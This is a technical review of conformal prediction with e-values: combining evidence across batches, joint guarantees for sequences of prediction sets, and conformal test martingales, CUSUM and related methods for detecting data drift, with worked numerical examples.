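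Their transformation depends on the data, which is safe only if the transformation treats the new example and the calibration examples alike. Operators who tried all three scores in the table and reported the largest e-value would break this rule unless they made the choice in the same way for every example. Fitting the score function on the calibration set also breaks it. As *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) points out, such a score can be unusually small for the examples it was fitted to, so an ordinary new example looks strange by comparison.

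### Converting a rank into an e-value

Operators can also compute the conformal p-value first and convert it to an e-value. The function ½ × p^(−1/2) has an integral of 1 between 0 and 1, so it turns every p-value into an e-value. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. An e-value of 20 requires a p-value of at most 1/1,600, which takes at least 1,599 calibration examples.

This function is the κ = ½ case of a family that Ramdas and Wang write as κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. A smaller κ gives larger e-values for very small p-values. With κ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes about 398, compared with 50 for κ = ½. The operators have to choose κ before they see the p-value. The earlier conversion, 1/√p − 1, gives larger e-values than ½ × p^(−1/2) when p is small, but it gives 0 when p = 1, which makes any product of e-values that includes it 0. The function ½ × p^(−1/2) never falls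 below ½, so a single observation can at most halve the product.

A conformal p-value can take only n + 1 values, so converting it to an e-value loses some evidence when n is small. With nine calibration scores, the converted value averages 0.79 under the null, although an e-value may average up to 1. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) avoids this loss by dividing any nonnegative function of the rank by its average over all possible ranks. For "technical", whose p-value is 0.1, this raises the e-value from 1.58 to 1.99.

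### Why one calibration set cannot serve every product

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states that conformal e-values, unlike conformal p-values, can be combined across time. However, they can be combined by multiplication only if each e-value has mean at most 1 given the earlier ones. E-values that share a calibration set generally don't meet this condition.

A small example shows the problem. It has one calibration score and two test scores, all independent and equal to 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. The null hypothesis is true. The e-value for each test score is twice the test score divided by the sum of the test and calibration scores, or 1 if both are 0. The table lists all eight equally likely cases, along with two variants in which the first test score joins the pool before the second e-value is computed.

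| Calibration, test 1, test 2 | E₁ | E₂, same calibration set | Product | E₂, growing pool | Product | Growing pool, continuing only if E₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
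| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **1** | **1** | **1.25** | **1** | **1** | **1.125** |

When both e-values use the same calibration set, each has mean 1, but their product has mean 1.25 because both depend on the same calibration score. If that score is 0, both e-values average 1.5, and if it is 1, both average 0.5. The product averages 2.25 in half of the cases and 0.25 in the other half.

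Ranks have the same problem. Van Meer and Koning derive the correct probabilities for new scores that are all ranked against one fixed set. With nine calibration scores and no ties, the first new score exceeds all nine with probability 1/10. If it does, the second exceeds all nine with probability 2/11, because the first result is evidence that the calibration scores are low. If both do, the third does with probability 3/12. The probability that all three exceed the calibration scores is therefore 1/220, whereas an operator who assumed independence would calculate 1/1,000.

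Violating the independence assumption does not always enlarge the prediction sets noticeably. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) tested products of e-values in a system that predicts several concepts for an input and derives a label from them. The product required an independence that does not hold in practice, and the experiment also involved data leakage. Still, the average set contained 1.74 labels and 4.97 concepts, below the limits of 2 and 5. These figures measure only set size, and small sets can still miss the true label too often.

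Reusing calibration examples can also invalidate a system that filters inputs in stages. Suppose the operators set a threshold at one of the calibration scores, discard everything above it, and calibrate the next stage on the survivors. The calibration example that set the threshold always survives and has the highest score among the survivors, while the new example never sets the threshold. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* shows that this can break exchangeability. If the score functions are fixed and ties have probability zero, the operators can restore exchangeability by keeping only calibration examples strictly below the threshold, while still admitting new examples at or below it.

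### Adding each new score to the pool

In the growing-pool columns of the table, the second test score is compared with both earlier scores as well as itself. The product again has mean 1. To see why, suppose we know the second test score and the two earlier scores, but not which of those two came first. That is enough to compute E₂. Both orders are equally likely, so E₁ still has mean 1, and the product has the same mean as E₂, which is 1. The same argument works for any number of observations fixed in advance.

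It fails when the operators choose when to stop. If they continue to the second test score only when E₁ = 1, the mean rises to 1.125. E₁ equals 1 when the first two scores are both 0, in which case the second e-value averages 2, or both 1, in which case it averages 0.5. The overall average is 1.25, so continuing raises the mean. Stopping when E₁ = 2 avoids lowering it, because the second e-value would average only 0.75.

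In *Conformal e-prediction for change detection*, Vovk (2020) noted that such a product is not a martingale and named it a "conformal e-pseudomartingale". In *Conformal e-testing*, a later version of this work, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2020) proved that the product is a valid e-value at any fixed time but can violate Ville's inequality. For any threshold, they constructed exchangeable data and a product that reaches it with probability as close to 1 as desired.

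Their construction works with the soft-rank e-value if the score is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose a healthy classifier makes independent errors at a constant rate of 1 in 1,000. The product stays at 1 until the first error. If that error is the Nth message, its e-value is N and the product jumps to N. The product therefore reaches at least 20 unless one of the first 19 messages is an error, so the chance of a false alarm is about 98%. The next correct answer sets the product to zero, so a check at a time fixed in advance would rarely coincide with the peak.

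This is a deliberately bad case. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024), which compared methods for detecting changes, found that in typical simulations the final values of e-pseudomartingales before a change were distributed much like those of genuine martingales. The paper leaves open whether a weaker guarantee can be proved. Until someone proves one, operators who want to act at any moment cannot rely on the threshold 1/α for these products.

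### Two sound ways to accumulate evidence

One sound method uses fresh calibration data for every batch. With 1,000 labelled messages from launch, the operators could form 20 groups of 50 and compare each new batch with an unused group. Given everything seen earlier, the new batch and its group are still exchangeable under the null, so each e-value has mean 1 and the running product is a test martingale. If a batch contains several new messages, the operators can average their e-values, since the average is valid even when the e-values share calibration data. They must decide whether to continue and how much to bet before they look at a group's scores. Prediction sets that cover many batches at once use the same construction.

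Fresh groups use up labelled data quickly. If the scores are independent and bounded, operators can instead reuse one large set by replacing its average score with a cautious upper bound on the true mean. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) tests this with 5,000 calibration images, whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.158. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to differ from the true mean, adding 0.02 gives a valid upper bound with probability of about 98%. At α = 0.2, this raises the threshold for excluding a label from 0.79 to 0.89. Of 5,000 test images, 4,150 still received a single label. If the bound holds, each new score divided by 0.178 has mean at most 1 regardless of earlier scores, so operators can multiply these ratios. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most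 α plus about 2%.

The other sound method uses online rank p-values. The operators rank each new score among all the scores so far, including itself, and then add it to the pool. They break ties at random:

pₙ = (number of larger scores + U × number of equal scores) / n

Here U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the new score counts as equal to itself. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) explains that under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are independent because the order of the earlier scores gives no information about where the next one will rank. Each converted value ½ × pₙ^(−1/2) therefore has mean 1 given the earlier p-values, so the running product is a test martingale. Drift monitors bet on the same p-values with more adaptable functions.

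Operators who prefer to rank every new score against the original calibration set can use van Meer and Koning's corrected probabilities. In the example with nine calibration scores, a bet that the new score exceeds all nine pays 10 times the stake the first time. If it wins, the same bet should pay only 11/2 times the stake the next time, and 12/3 times after a second win.

Both rank methods require that decisions to bet or stop depend only on the ranks, not on the scores. Van Meer and Koning note that no useful test martingale for exchangeability exists if the operators may use all the data. Suppose the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the first two are 0.01 and 0.02. The third will exceed both with probability 0.98, but given only the ranks of the first two, the probability is 1/3. A bet of 1 that pays 3 if this happens is fair to someone who sees only ranks, but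 returns 2.94 on average to someone who places it after seeing the first two scores.

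## Can prediction sets be right for every future batch at once?

A prediction set at α = 0.1 may miss the true label one time in ten, so operators who use one set a day should expect up to 36 misses a year. If a single miss would do serious harm, they may want a stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, every set in the series contains its true label.

Ordinary conformal sets quickly lose this joint guarantee. Bach (2025), in *Recent Advances in Conformal Prediction*, shows that without ties, an ordinary set contains the true label with probability exactly r/(n + 1), where r is the position of the threshold among the n sorted calibration scores. With 19 examples and α = 0.1, r is 18, so each set is right with probability 0.9, and two sets from independent batches are both right with probability 0.81. By the same formula, the joint guarantee at this α fails at the second batch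 for any calibration set of nine or more examples. With fewer than nine, the sets contain every label.

### One error budget for the whole series

Gauthier and colleagues restore the guarantee with a running product of e-values. Each batch t consists of some labelled calibration examples and one new input. The operators compute the soft-rank e-value Eₜ(y) for every possible label y of the new input, using only that batch's calibration scores. Their prediction set is

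Cₜ = all labels y for which Mₜ₋₁ × (1 − λₜ + λₜEₜ(y)) < 1/α.

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the product of the factors 1 − λ + λE from all earlier batches, each computed with the true label, and λₜ is the betting fraction. At the true label, the left-hand side equals Mₜ, so the set misses that label exactly when Mₜ reaches 1/α. Because Mₜ is a test martingale, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of this ever happening is at most α.

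The last factor must include its betting fraction λ. The slides by Gauthier and colleagues multiply Mₜ₋₁ by Eₜ(y) alone, which is the same rule when λ = 1, the value in their experiment. With smaller fractions, leaving λ out breaks the guarantee. If λ is close to 0, Mₜ₋₁ stays near 1 and every batch gets the full error allowance α again.

The proof requires the examples *within* each batch to be exchangeable given everything that happened before, but it places no condition on how one batch relates to the next. Customers can write about different things in March than in February, and the operators can retrain the classifier between batches, because each new batch has its own calibration data. A price rise announced between a day's calibration messages and the new message would still invalidate that day's set.

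The method also needs the true label of each new input before the next set is due, and it covers only one new input per batch. If the operators label 50 messages each morning and build sets for 1,000 others, the guarantee applies only to one message a day that they chose beforehand.

In the earlier example with nine calibration messages, using the odds score with α = 0.2 and λ = 1, the threshold on the first day is 5 and the set is again {billing, cancellation}. If the true label is billing, the product falls to that label's e-value, 0.72, and a label must have an e-value of at least 6.94 to be excluded the next day. If the true label is cancellation, the product rises to 1.65 and the next day's threshold falls to 3.03.

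So the sets widen after the classifier has done well and shrink after it has done badly, which is the opposite of what most operators would want. The rule assumes exchangeability, under which a high e-value is due to chance, and it has no way to detect that the classifier has become less reliable.

### How the score affects the sets

Gauthier and colleagues tried the method on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters with 62 classes, using α = 0.15, λ = 1 and the score 1/q^(1/4), where q is the model's probability for the label. This score makes labels hard to exclude. If almost all calibration scores are close to 1, a label leaves the first set only when its own score is about 6.7 or more, meaning the model gave it a probability below roughly 1 in 2,000. Once the product has halved, that probability must be below roughly 1 in 32,000. A larger exponent would separate the labels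 better at first, but it would also make the e-values of true labels more variable, which uses up the budget faster.

### Levels that sum to α

A simpler method is to give each batch its own level and use ordinary conformal sets. By the union bound, the chance of any miss is at most the sum of the levels, however the batches depend on one another. If the levels are equal, the operators must know the number of batches in advance. With 50 batches and α = 0.15, each batch would get a level of 0.15/50 = 0.003 and would need at least 333 calibration examples before its prediction sets could exclude any label.

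When the number of predictions is known and they all share one calibration sample, operators can improve on equal levels. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* gives a method that takes m unlabelled inputs and returns a set of label combinations. The union bound rejects a combination only if one of its p-values is at most α/m. The method uses the Simes inequality, which also allows it to reject a combination when several of its p-values are moderately small. With two inputs and α = 0.1, equal levels reject a pair of labels if either p-value is at most 0.05, while the basic Simes rule also rejects it if both are at most 0.1.

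The union bound also works when the number of batches is unknown, because an infinite series of levels can have a finite sum. If batch t gets the level 6α/(π²t²), the levels add up to exactly α. However, the levels soon become too small for the calibration data:

| Batch | Level at α = 0.1 | Highest ranks excluded with 99 calibration examples | Calibration examples needed to exclude anything |
|---|---|---|---|
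| 1 | 0.061 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 0 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.00061 | 0 | 1,644 |
| 50 | 0.000024 | 0 | 41,123 |

With 99 calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 0.01, so from the third batch on every set contains every label. The operators could do slightly better by allowing a 0.01 chance of error on each of ten batches of their choice and returning all labels for the others. Rank-based sets cannot do much better than this, because a set that excludes only the highest of 100 ranks misses the true label with probability 0.01. If the batches are independent, the chance that eleven such sets are all correct is 0.99¹¹, which is below 0.9.

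The product method can avoid this ceiling because it uses the sizes of the scores. It can exclude a label whose score is far larger than the calibration average, though true labels almost never score that high. But this depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution and the operators bet everything (λ = 1), the product typically shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 per batch. After five batches it is around 0.06, and then even the largest e-value that 99 calibration examples allow, 100, is too small to exclude a label. Here the product method can exclude labels for more batches than the schedule in the table, but for fewer than ten equal levels.

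The union bound also works when the true labels of earlier test inputs arrive months later or not at all, because it never uses those labels.

### Why the sets have to widen

Prediction sets cannot all be right forever if each one has a fixed chance of missing. If each set misses with probability at least ε, independently of the others, the chance that the first t sets are all right is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which tends to 0 as t grows. With ε = 0.01, this bound falls below one half after 69 batches. To have a 0.85 chance that all sets are right over 50 independent batches with equal miss rates, each set may miss only about once in 308 times.

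Over an unlimited run, the miss probabilities must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Prediction sets can stay small for inputs that leave no real doubt, but for ordinary inputs they must grow until they exclude almost nothing, unless the model or the available information keeps improving. Larger calibration sets postpone this growth, but the required size rises quickly, as the table shows.

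In the product method, prediction sets widen because the product of e-values tends to shrink, which makes labels harder to exclude. Under exchangeability, the mean of E is 1, but the mean of log E is negative unless E always equals 1, because the logarithm is concave (Jensen's inequality). If the e-values are also independent and identically distributed, the product goes to 0 in almost every run by the law of large numbers. Its expected value stays at 1 only because rare runs reach very large values. This decline is harmless in a monitor that waits for the product to reach 20, because it means a healthy system rarely comes close to an alarm.

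A smaller betting fraction slows the decline but weakens each exclusion. To leave the set, a label needs an e-value of at least

1 + (1/(αMₜ₋₁) − 1)/λₜ.

Suppose the true label's e-value is 0.9 in nine batches out of ten and 1.9 in the tenth. The table shows the e-value a label needs to be excluded at α = 0.15 when exactly one in ten past batches has had the higher value.

| Betting fraction | In the first batch | After 50 batches | After 200 batches |
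|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 31 | about 3,060 |
| 0.5 | 12.3 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 59 | 64 |

Betting everything gives the smallest sets at first, but they later become useless. Betting a fraction of 0.1 gives sets that barely change over 200 batches, but even the first ones exclude only labels with extreme scores. This fraction also requires at least 57 calibration examples to exclude any label, because an e-value computed from n examples cannot exceed n + 1. Operators who know roughly how long the series will be can choose the fraction accordingly.

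### Reliable sets in place of a perfect series

Operators can avoid the endless widening by accepting a weaker guarantee, under which each set's probability of missing, given all the data so far, is at most α. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) studies the requirement that this bound hold for all sets in a stream at once with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ.

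Ordinary calibration does not guarantee even that, because its 10% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have drawn, and they have drawn only one. With 99 independent calibration examples, the miss rate of the threshold in use has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 10%. If the data are independent and come from one fixed distribution, a more cautious threshold solves the problem. Fang describes a method by Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla that takes the threshold from a confidence sequence for the quantile of the scores, or from a union bound over time. As calibration data accumulate, this threshold can approach the ideal one instead of moving away from it.

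Fang proves that no method with bounded prediction sets can meet this demand, either, without assumptions about how the distribution may change. The operators must publish each set before they see the response, and a sudden shift at that moment can move the response so far away that the set almost surely misses it. In classification, the shift can make the new input certain to have a label that the set excluded. Fang therefore limits averages of the miss rates over time.

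The batch method of Gauthier and colleagues is compatible with this result because it does not have to handle an unannounced shift. Its calibration examples come from the new batch, after the distribution has changed. Its use on a stream therefore depends mainly on whether operators can get fresh labels before they need each prediction.

### One input examined in stages

*COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar-sounding guarantee for a much shorter sequence, the fixed number of stages in which information arrives about a single input. For example, a doctor may examine a patient's skin and then use the current set of possible diagnoses to decide whether to order a biopsy. "Any-stage validity" means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the true diagnosis at *every* stage, so the doctor may stop at any of them.

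A method that calibrates each stage separately at level α accumulates errors across stages. In a simulation with three classes, three stages and α = 0.1, the share of inputs it had missed at least once rose from 0.099 after the first stage to 0.213 after the third.

COINS divides a fixed number of exclusions among the stages. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, there are ten exclusions to spend, for instance 4, 3 and 3. For each trial label, the procedure is:

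1. Add the new example with its trial label to the 99 calibration examples.
2. Remove the four examples with the highest first-stage scores.
3. Remove the three of the remaining 96 with the highest second-stage scores, then the three of the remaining 93 with the highest third-stage scores.
4. Drop the trial label as soon as the new example is among those removed.

When the candidate label is the true one, all 100 examples are exchangeable and exactly ten are removed, so without ties the chance of losing the true label at some stage is exactly 10/100. Dividing α among the stages by the union bound is less efficient, because the examples with the highest second-stage scores may be ones the first stage already excluded, and excluding them again has no effect. Li and colleagues prove that COINS sets are never larger than union-bound sets with a matching division of α.

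COINS also corresponds to an e-process. After the first stage, the process equals 1/α = 10 if the new example has been removed, which has probability 0.04, and 0.625 if it has survived, so its mean is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the example keeps surviving, the process falls to about 0.32 after the second stage and to 0 after the third. As in the batch method, each survival lowers the process, which measures how much of the error budget remains. With three stages, the operators can plan to use the whole budget by the end.

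Li and colleagues can also learn how to divide the exclusions. They use one part of the calibration data to find the division that best serves a goal, such as reaching a single diagnosis before the biopsy, and the other part for the final calibration. In the simulation, the learned division moved exclusions to later stages when the informative features arrived later.

For the customer messages, COINS would suit a system that reads the subject line first, then the full text and finally the customer's account history. For a single message, it would limit the chance that the true category drops out at any of the three stages. Each new message would bring another 10% chance of a miss, so COINS gives no joint guarantee over a stream of messages.

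## How does a monitor detect that incoming data have changed?

Prediction sets are reliable only while new messages are exchangeable with the calibration messages. A drift monitor takes exchangeability as its null hypothesis and accumulates evidence against it. The standard one is the conformal test martingale, a running product of bets on the online rank p-values introduced earlier.

### From a score to an alarm

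For each newly labelled message, the operators take four steps:

1. Compute its nonconformity score.
2. Compute its online rank p-value, using a fresh random number U to break ties.
3. Multiply the accumulated evidence by f(p), where f is a betting function fixed before this message.
4. Raise the alarm if the product is at least 1/α. Otherwise, add the score to the pool and wait for the next message.

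A betting function is any nonnegative function whose integral from 0 to 1 equals 1, such as the earlier conversion ½ × p^(−1/2). If the data are exchangeable, the product is then a test martingale, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

With f(p) = ½ × p^(−1/2), p-values below 0.25 increase the evidence and p-values above 0.25 reduce it. The table continues from the nine calibration messages used earlier, and the skeptic starts betting with the tenth message. No two scores are equal, so each p-value is the number of larger scores plus U, divided by the number of scores so far.

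| Message | Score | Larger scores | U | p-value | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.97 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 11th | 0.90 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.118 | 1.45 | 3.25 |
| 12th | 0.20 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.63 | 2.04 |

The random number U matters most when many scores are equal. For example, if errors score 1, correct answers score 0, and 10 of 100 messages are errors, a correct answer gets a random p-value between 0.1 and 1. Without U, the p-values would not be uniform. But because U is random, two teams with the same data can get somewhat different evidence.

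The bet ½ × p^(−1/2) wins only when scores rise. If the classifier became more confident in the correct labels, the p-values would cluster near 1 and the bet would lose, even though the data had changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a strategy that can win in both directions. It splits the skeptic's money into three accounts. It bets the first on small p-values with the factor 1.5 − p, bets the second on large ones with the factor 0.5 + p, and leaves the third unbet. Before each observation, it takes 1% from every account and shares the total equally among them, so an account that has been losing can recover when the data change. Van Meer and Koning describe a more flexible alternative, which estimates the density of the past p-values and uses it as the next betting function.

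Vovk and colleagues tried their strategy on models that predict the quality of wine. They trained the models on white wines and then gave them data on either more white wines or 1,599 red ones. With a random forest, the martingales rose to about 10⁷⁰ on the red wines and fell on the white ones.

The choice of score greatly affected how quickly the alarm came. In a second experiment with an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network scored by its signed error and 720 for a support vector model scored by the size of its error alone. The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, was the distance from a wine to its nearest neighbour in the training data. This score doesn't use labels, so one like it would let the operators of the message classifier monitor every message instead of only the 50 that staff label each day. However, it would also detect changes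 in the messages that the classifier handled well.

### What the operators may look at

Operators may stop or bet only according to the ranks of the scores, because using the scores themselves can inflate the evidence even when the data have not changed. Suppose the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the skeptic has not bet on the first, so the evidence starts at 1. The operators stop if the first score is above 0.5 and otherwise wait for the second. When they wait, the second score exceeds the first 75% of the time. With the bet ½ × p^(−1/2), where p is the second score's conformal p-value, a higher second score multiplies the evidence by 1.41 on average and a lower one by 0.59, so waiting multiplies it by 1.21 on average. They wait half the time, so the evidence when they stop averages 1.10, but an e-value may average at most 1.

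The false-alarm guarantee at the threshold 1/α still holds if operators look at the raw data when deciding whether to stop. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the product *ever* reaches 1/α, and operators who stop early, for any reason, can only miss some of those crossings. But if the raw data influenced their decision, they cannot report the product at that moment as an e-value or multiply it by evidence from a later study.

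Choosing the bets or the scores from raw data is more dangerous because it can also invalidate the alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives the extreme example of a score that is 0 for every message already in the pool and 1 for anything new. This score uses only past data, yet it makes each new message look like the strangest so far. The paper's method learns a better score as it goes, but only from past ranks, and the paper proves that the resulting p-values are still independent and uniform.

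*Testing exchangeability* (2021) explains that with the full data, the only martingales for exchangeability are constants, so some loss of information is unavoidable. The method in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) discards much less than ranking does. Its skeptic receives the observations two at a time and bets on which came first. Between pairs, operators may look at all the data so far.

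### Why a long quiet period delays the alarm

Under the null, the average of log f(p) for the bet ½ × p^(−1/2) is log ½ + ½, or about −0.19. After 100 messages with no change, the skeptic's 1 euro has typically shrunk to e^(−19.3), or about 4 billionths of a euro. When a change comes, the bets must win back this loss before the product can reach 20.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, when the change comes late, the delay is almost always at least about 9% of that time. Mixing several betting functions does not solve the problem, because all of them may have lost money before the change.

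The pool makes the delay worse because changed messages join it, and later ones then look less unusual in comparison. In the wine experiment, some martingales stopped growing after several hundred red wines, when red wine had become normal. If the change comes very early, the detector may never gather enough evidence. A stream that changes after ten messages differs from an unchanged stream of the new kind only in those ten. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a detector limits its lifetime probability of a false alarm to α for all distributions, then for any fixed length of the period before the change, there are some changes it detects with probability close to α or lower, however long it runs. Operators therefore need a reasonably large pool of scores from before the change.

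### Restarting the bets

Restarted detectors avoid the losses by giving a new skeptic 1 euro before every message. The CUSUM statistic, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is the wealth of the richest skeptic, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the wealth of all of them together. With a fixed betting function, the operators need to store only one number for each:

- CUSUMₙ = f(pₙ) × max(CUSUMₙ₋₁, 1)
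- SRₙ = f(pₙ) × (SRₙ₋₁ + 1)

Both start at 0. However long the quiet period has been, there is always a skeptic with a fresh euro when the change comes.

These new euros weaken the guarantee. After n messages the skeptics have received n euros, so under the null the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic averages n instead of 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo generalised this property in *E-detectors* (2022). An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time. If the operators raise the alarm when an e-detector reaches b, its value at that moment is at least b, so the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is also at least b.

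Even with a long average run length, a monitor can be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. With b = 10,000 and 50 labelled messages a day, a monitor watching a healthy classifier would average at least 200 days between false alarms, but it might raise many over the years. A test martingale with threshold 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The average run length can also be long even when many alarms come early. A detector that raises the alarm on the first message half the time, and otherwise on message 20,000, has an average run length of just over 10,000. E-detectors rule this out, because Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that if nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm at threshold b within the first t messages is at most t/b. For the classifier, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten days would be at most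 500/10,000, or 5%. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule that satisfies such a bound at every stopping time amounts to waiting for some e-detector to reach b.

Operators can also combine restarts with a limit on false alarms over the system's lifetime. They divide one euro among all the skeptics instead of giving each a full euro. For instance, the skeptic who starts at message k can receive 1/(k(k + 1)) euros, since these amounts add up to 1. The skeptics' combined wealth, plus the money not yet handed out, is a test martingale, so the threshold 1/α still applies. Later skeptics start with less and need larger gains, but the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the starting time.

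The next table compares approximate delays for the bet ½ × p^(−1/2), assuming that every score after the change is as high as the top tenth of the old scores. The delays include the effect of changed messages joining the pool.

| Quiet messages before the change | One product from the start, threshold 20 | Restarts sharing one euro, threshold 20 | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 18 | 13 |
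| 1,000 | 340 | 19 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 23 | 10 |

A less aggressive bet loses less during quiet periods, so restarts matter less. In the wine experiment with the signed error of a neural network, three methods had nearly the same median delay after 1,000 quiet wines: 55 wines for the unrestarted martingale (threshold 100), 55 for CUSUM (threshold 10,000) and 51 for Shiryaev–Roberts (threshold 1,000,000).

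Restarting is more complicated if the skeptic mixes several betting functions. The usual CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts formulas divide the current wealth by an earlier value, which leaves the money in the mixture distributed according to which bets did best in the quiet period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead give every new skeptic a fresh mixture. They prove that, for late changes, their method's delay is the shortest possible to a first approximation. With a lifetime limit, the delay is about (log T)/I, where T is the number of quiet messages and I is the information per changed message, meaning the average log-likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions. With an average run length of b, the delay is about (log b)/I. In simulations where the mean of normal data jumped from 0 to 1.2, restarts shortened the median delay by a factor of up to about 350.

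### Changes that do no harm

A test of exchangeability can correctly raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model. If a marketing campaign brings in many simple billing questions, the mix of messages changes, but the classifier may perform better than before. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone a covariate shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and labels a concept shift.

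The monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild covariate shift by weighting each calibration score in proportion to how much more common inputs like that one have become. If short messages are now twice as common, the score of a short calibration message counts twice as much in the p-value. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones supplies the weights and updates them as data arrive. If the weights are correct and the labels still depend on the inputs in the same way, the weighted p-values are again uniform.

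WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. One monitors only the inputs, using their distance to earlier inputs, and when this martingale passes a threshold, WATCH switches on the weighting. The main martingale monitors the model's errors and raises the alarm. If both have detected a change, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too severe for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale has detected one, WATCH diagnoses a concept shift. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method should raise no alarm if patients are somewhat younger than those the model was trained on, but it should raise one if they are much older or if a new microbe is unusually dangerous to children.

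They tested mild shifts on three tabular datasets, about bike rentals, superconducting materials and medical spending. The shift began after 500 test examples, and prediction intervals continued to cover at least 90% of the outcomes. Ordinary conformal martingales still raised alarms on all three datasets in the averaged results, and WATCH raised none. On images with artificial corruption, WATCH produced about a third as many unnecessary alarms:

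| Image data | Unnecessary alarms, WATCH / ordinary | Missed alarms, WATCH / ordinary | Average delay, WATCH / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST-C) | 7.3 / 25.4 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 156 / 285 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10-C), mild | 12.2 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 5.9 | 188 / 177 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10-C), severe | – | 0.9 / 1.2 | 130 / 170 |

Adaptation made WATCH slightly more likely to miss a change in the mild conditions. WATCH detected concept shifts on the tabular data with average delays of 121 to 183 examples, almost the same as ordinary martingales. A method that directly tests whether the prediction intervals miss too many outcomes took 514 to 985 examples.

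WATCH's false-alarm guarantee holds only if its estimated weights are correct. Its null hypothesis includes that claim, so an alarm may just mean that the estimate is poor. WATCH also stops adding scores to the pool once it starts to adapt. Later p-values then share one calibration set and are no longer independent, so the exact limit on false alarms does not apply in this phase. The diagnosis is also uncertain, because the input monitor may just need more data before it raises an alarm.

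### Monitoring probabilities instead of errors

A model that predicts a range of outcomes can become overconfident without becoming less accurate. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which looks for such changes. For every prediction, it records the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the model gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to temperatures of at most 25 degrees and the day reaches exactly 25, the PIT is 0.9. The PITs of a perfectly calibrated model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model has too many close to 0 and 1.

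PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of the PITs stays the same, not whether it is uniform. It therefore raises no alarm for a model that has been equally overconfident from the beginning, but may raise one if a model's calibration *improves*. The method ranks each PIT among all earlier ones, bets using a histogram of past p-values, and divides one euro among the restarts. Its update is Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))), where eₜ is the factor from the latest bet. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

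Farran tested PITMonitor at α = 0.05 on the synthetic benchmark FriedmanDrift, using 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 examples before the change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the remaining 96.2%. The average delay was 77 examples for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that at first affected only part of the input space and then spread. Its estimates of when the change happened were off by an average of 1.2 examples for abrupt changes, 6.8 for gradual ones and more than 1,800 for spreading ones.

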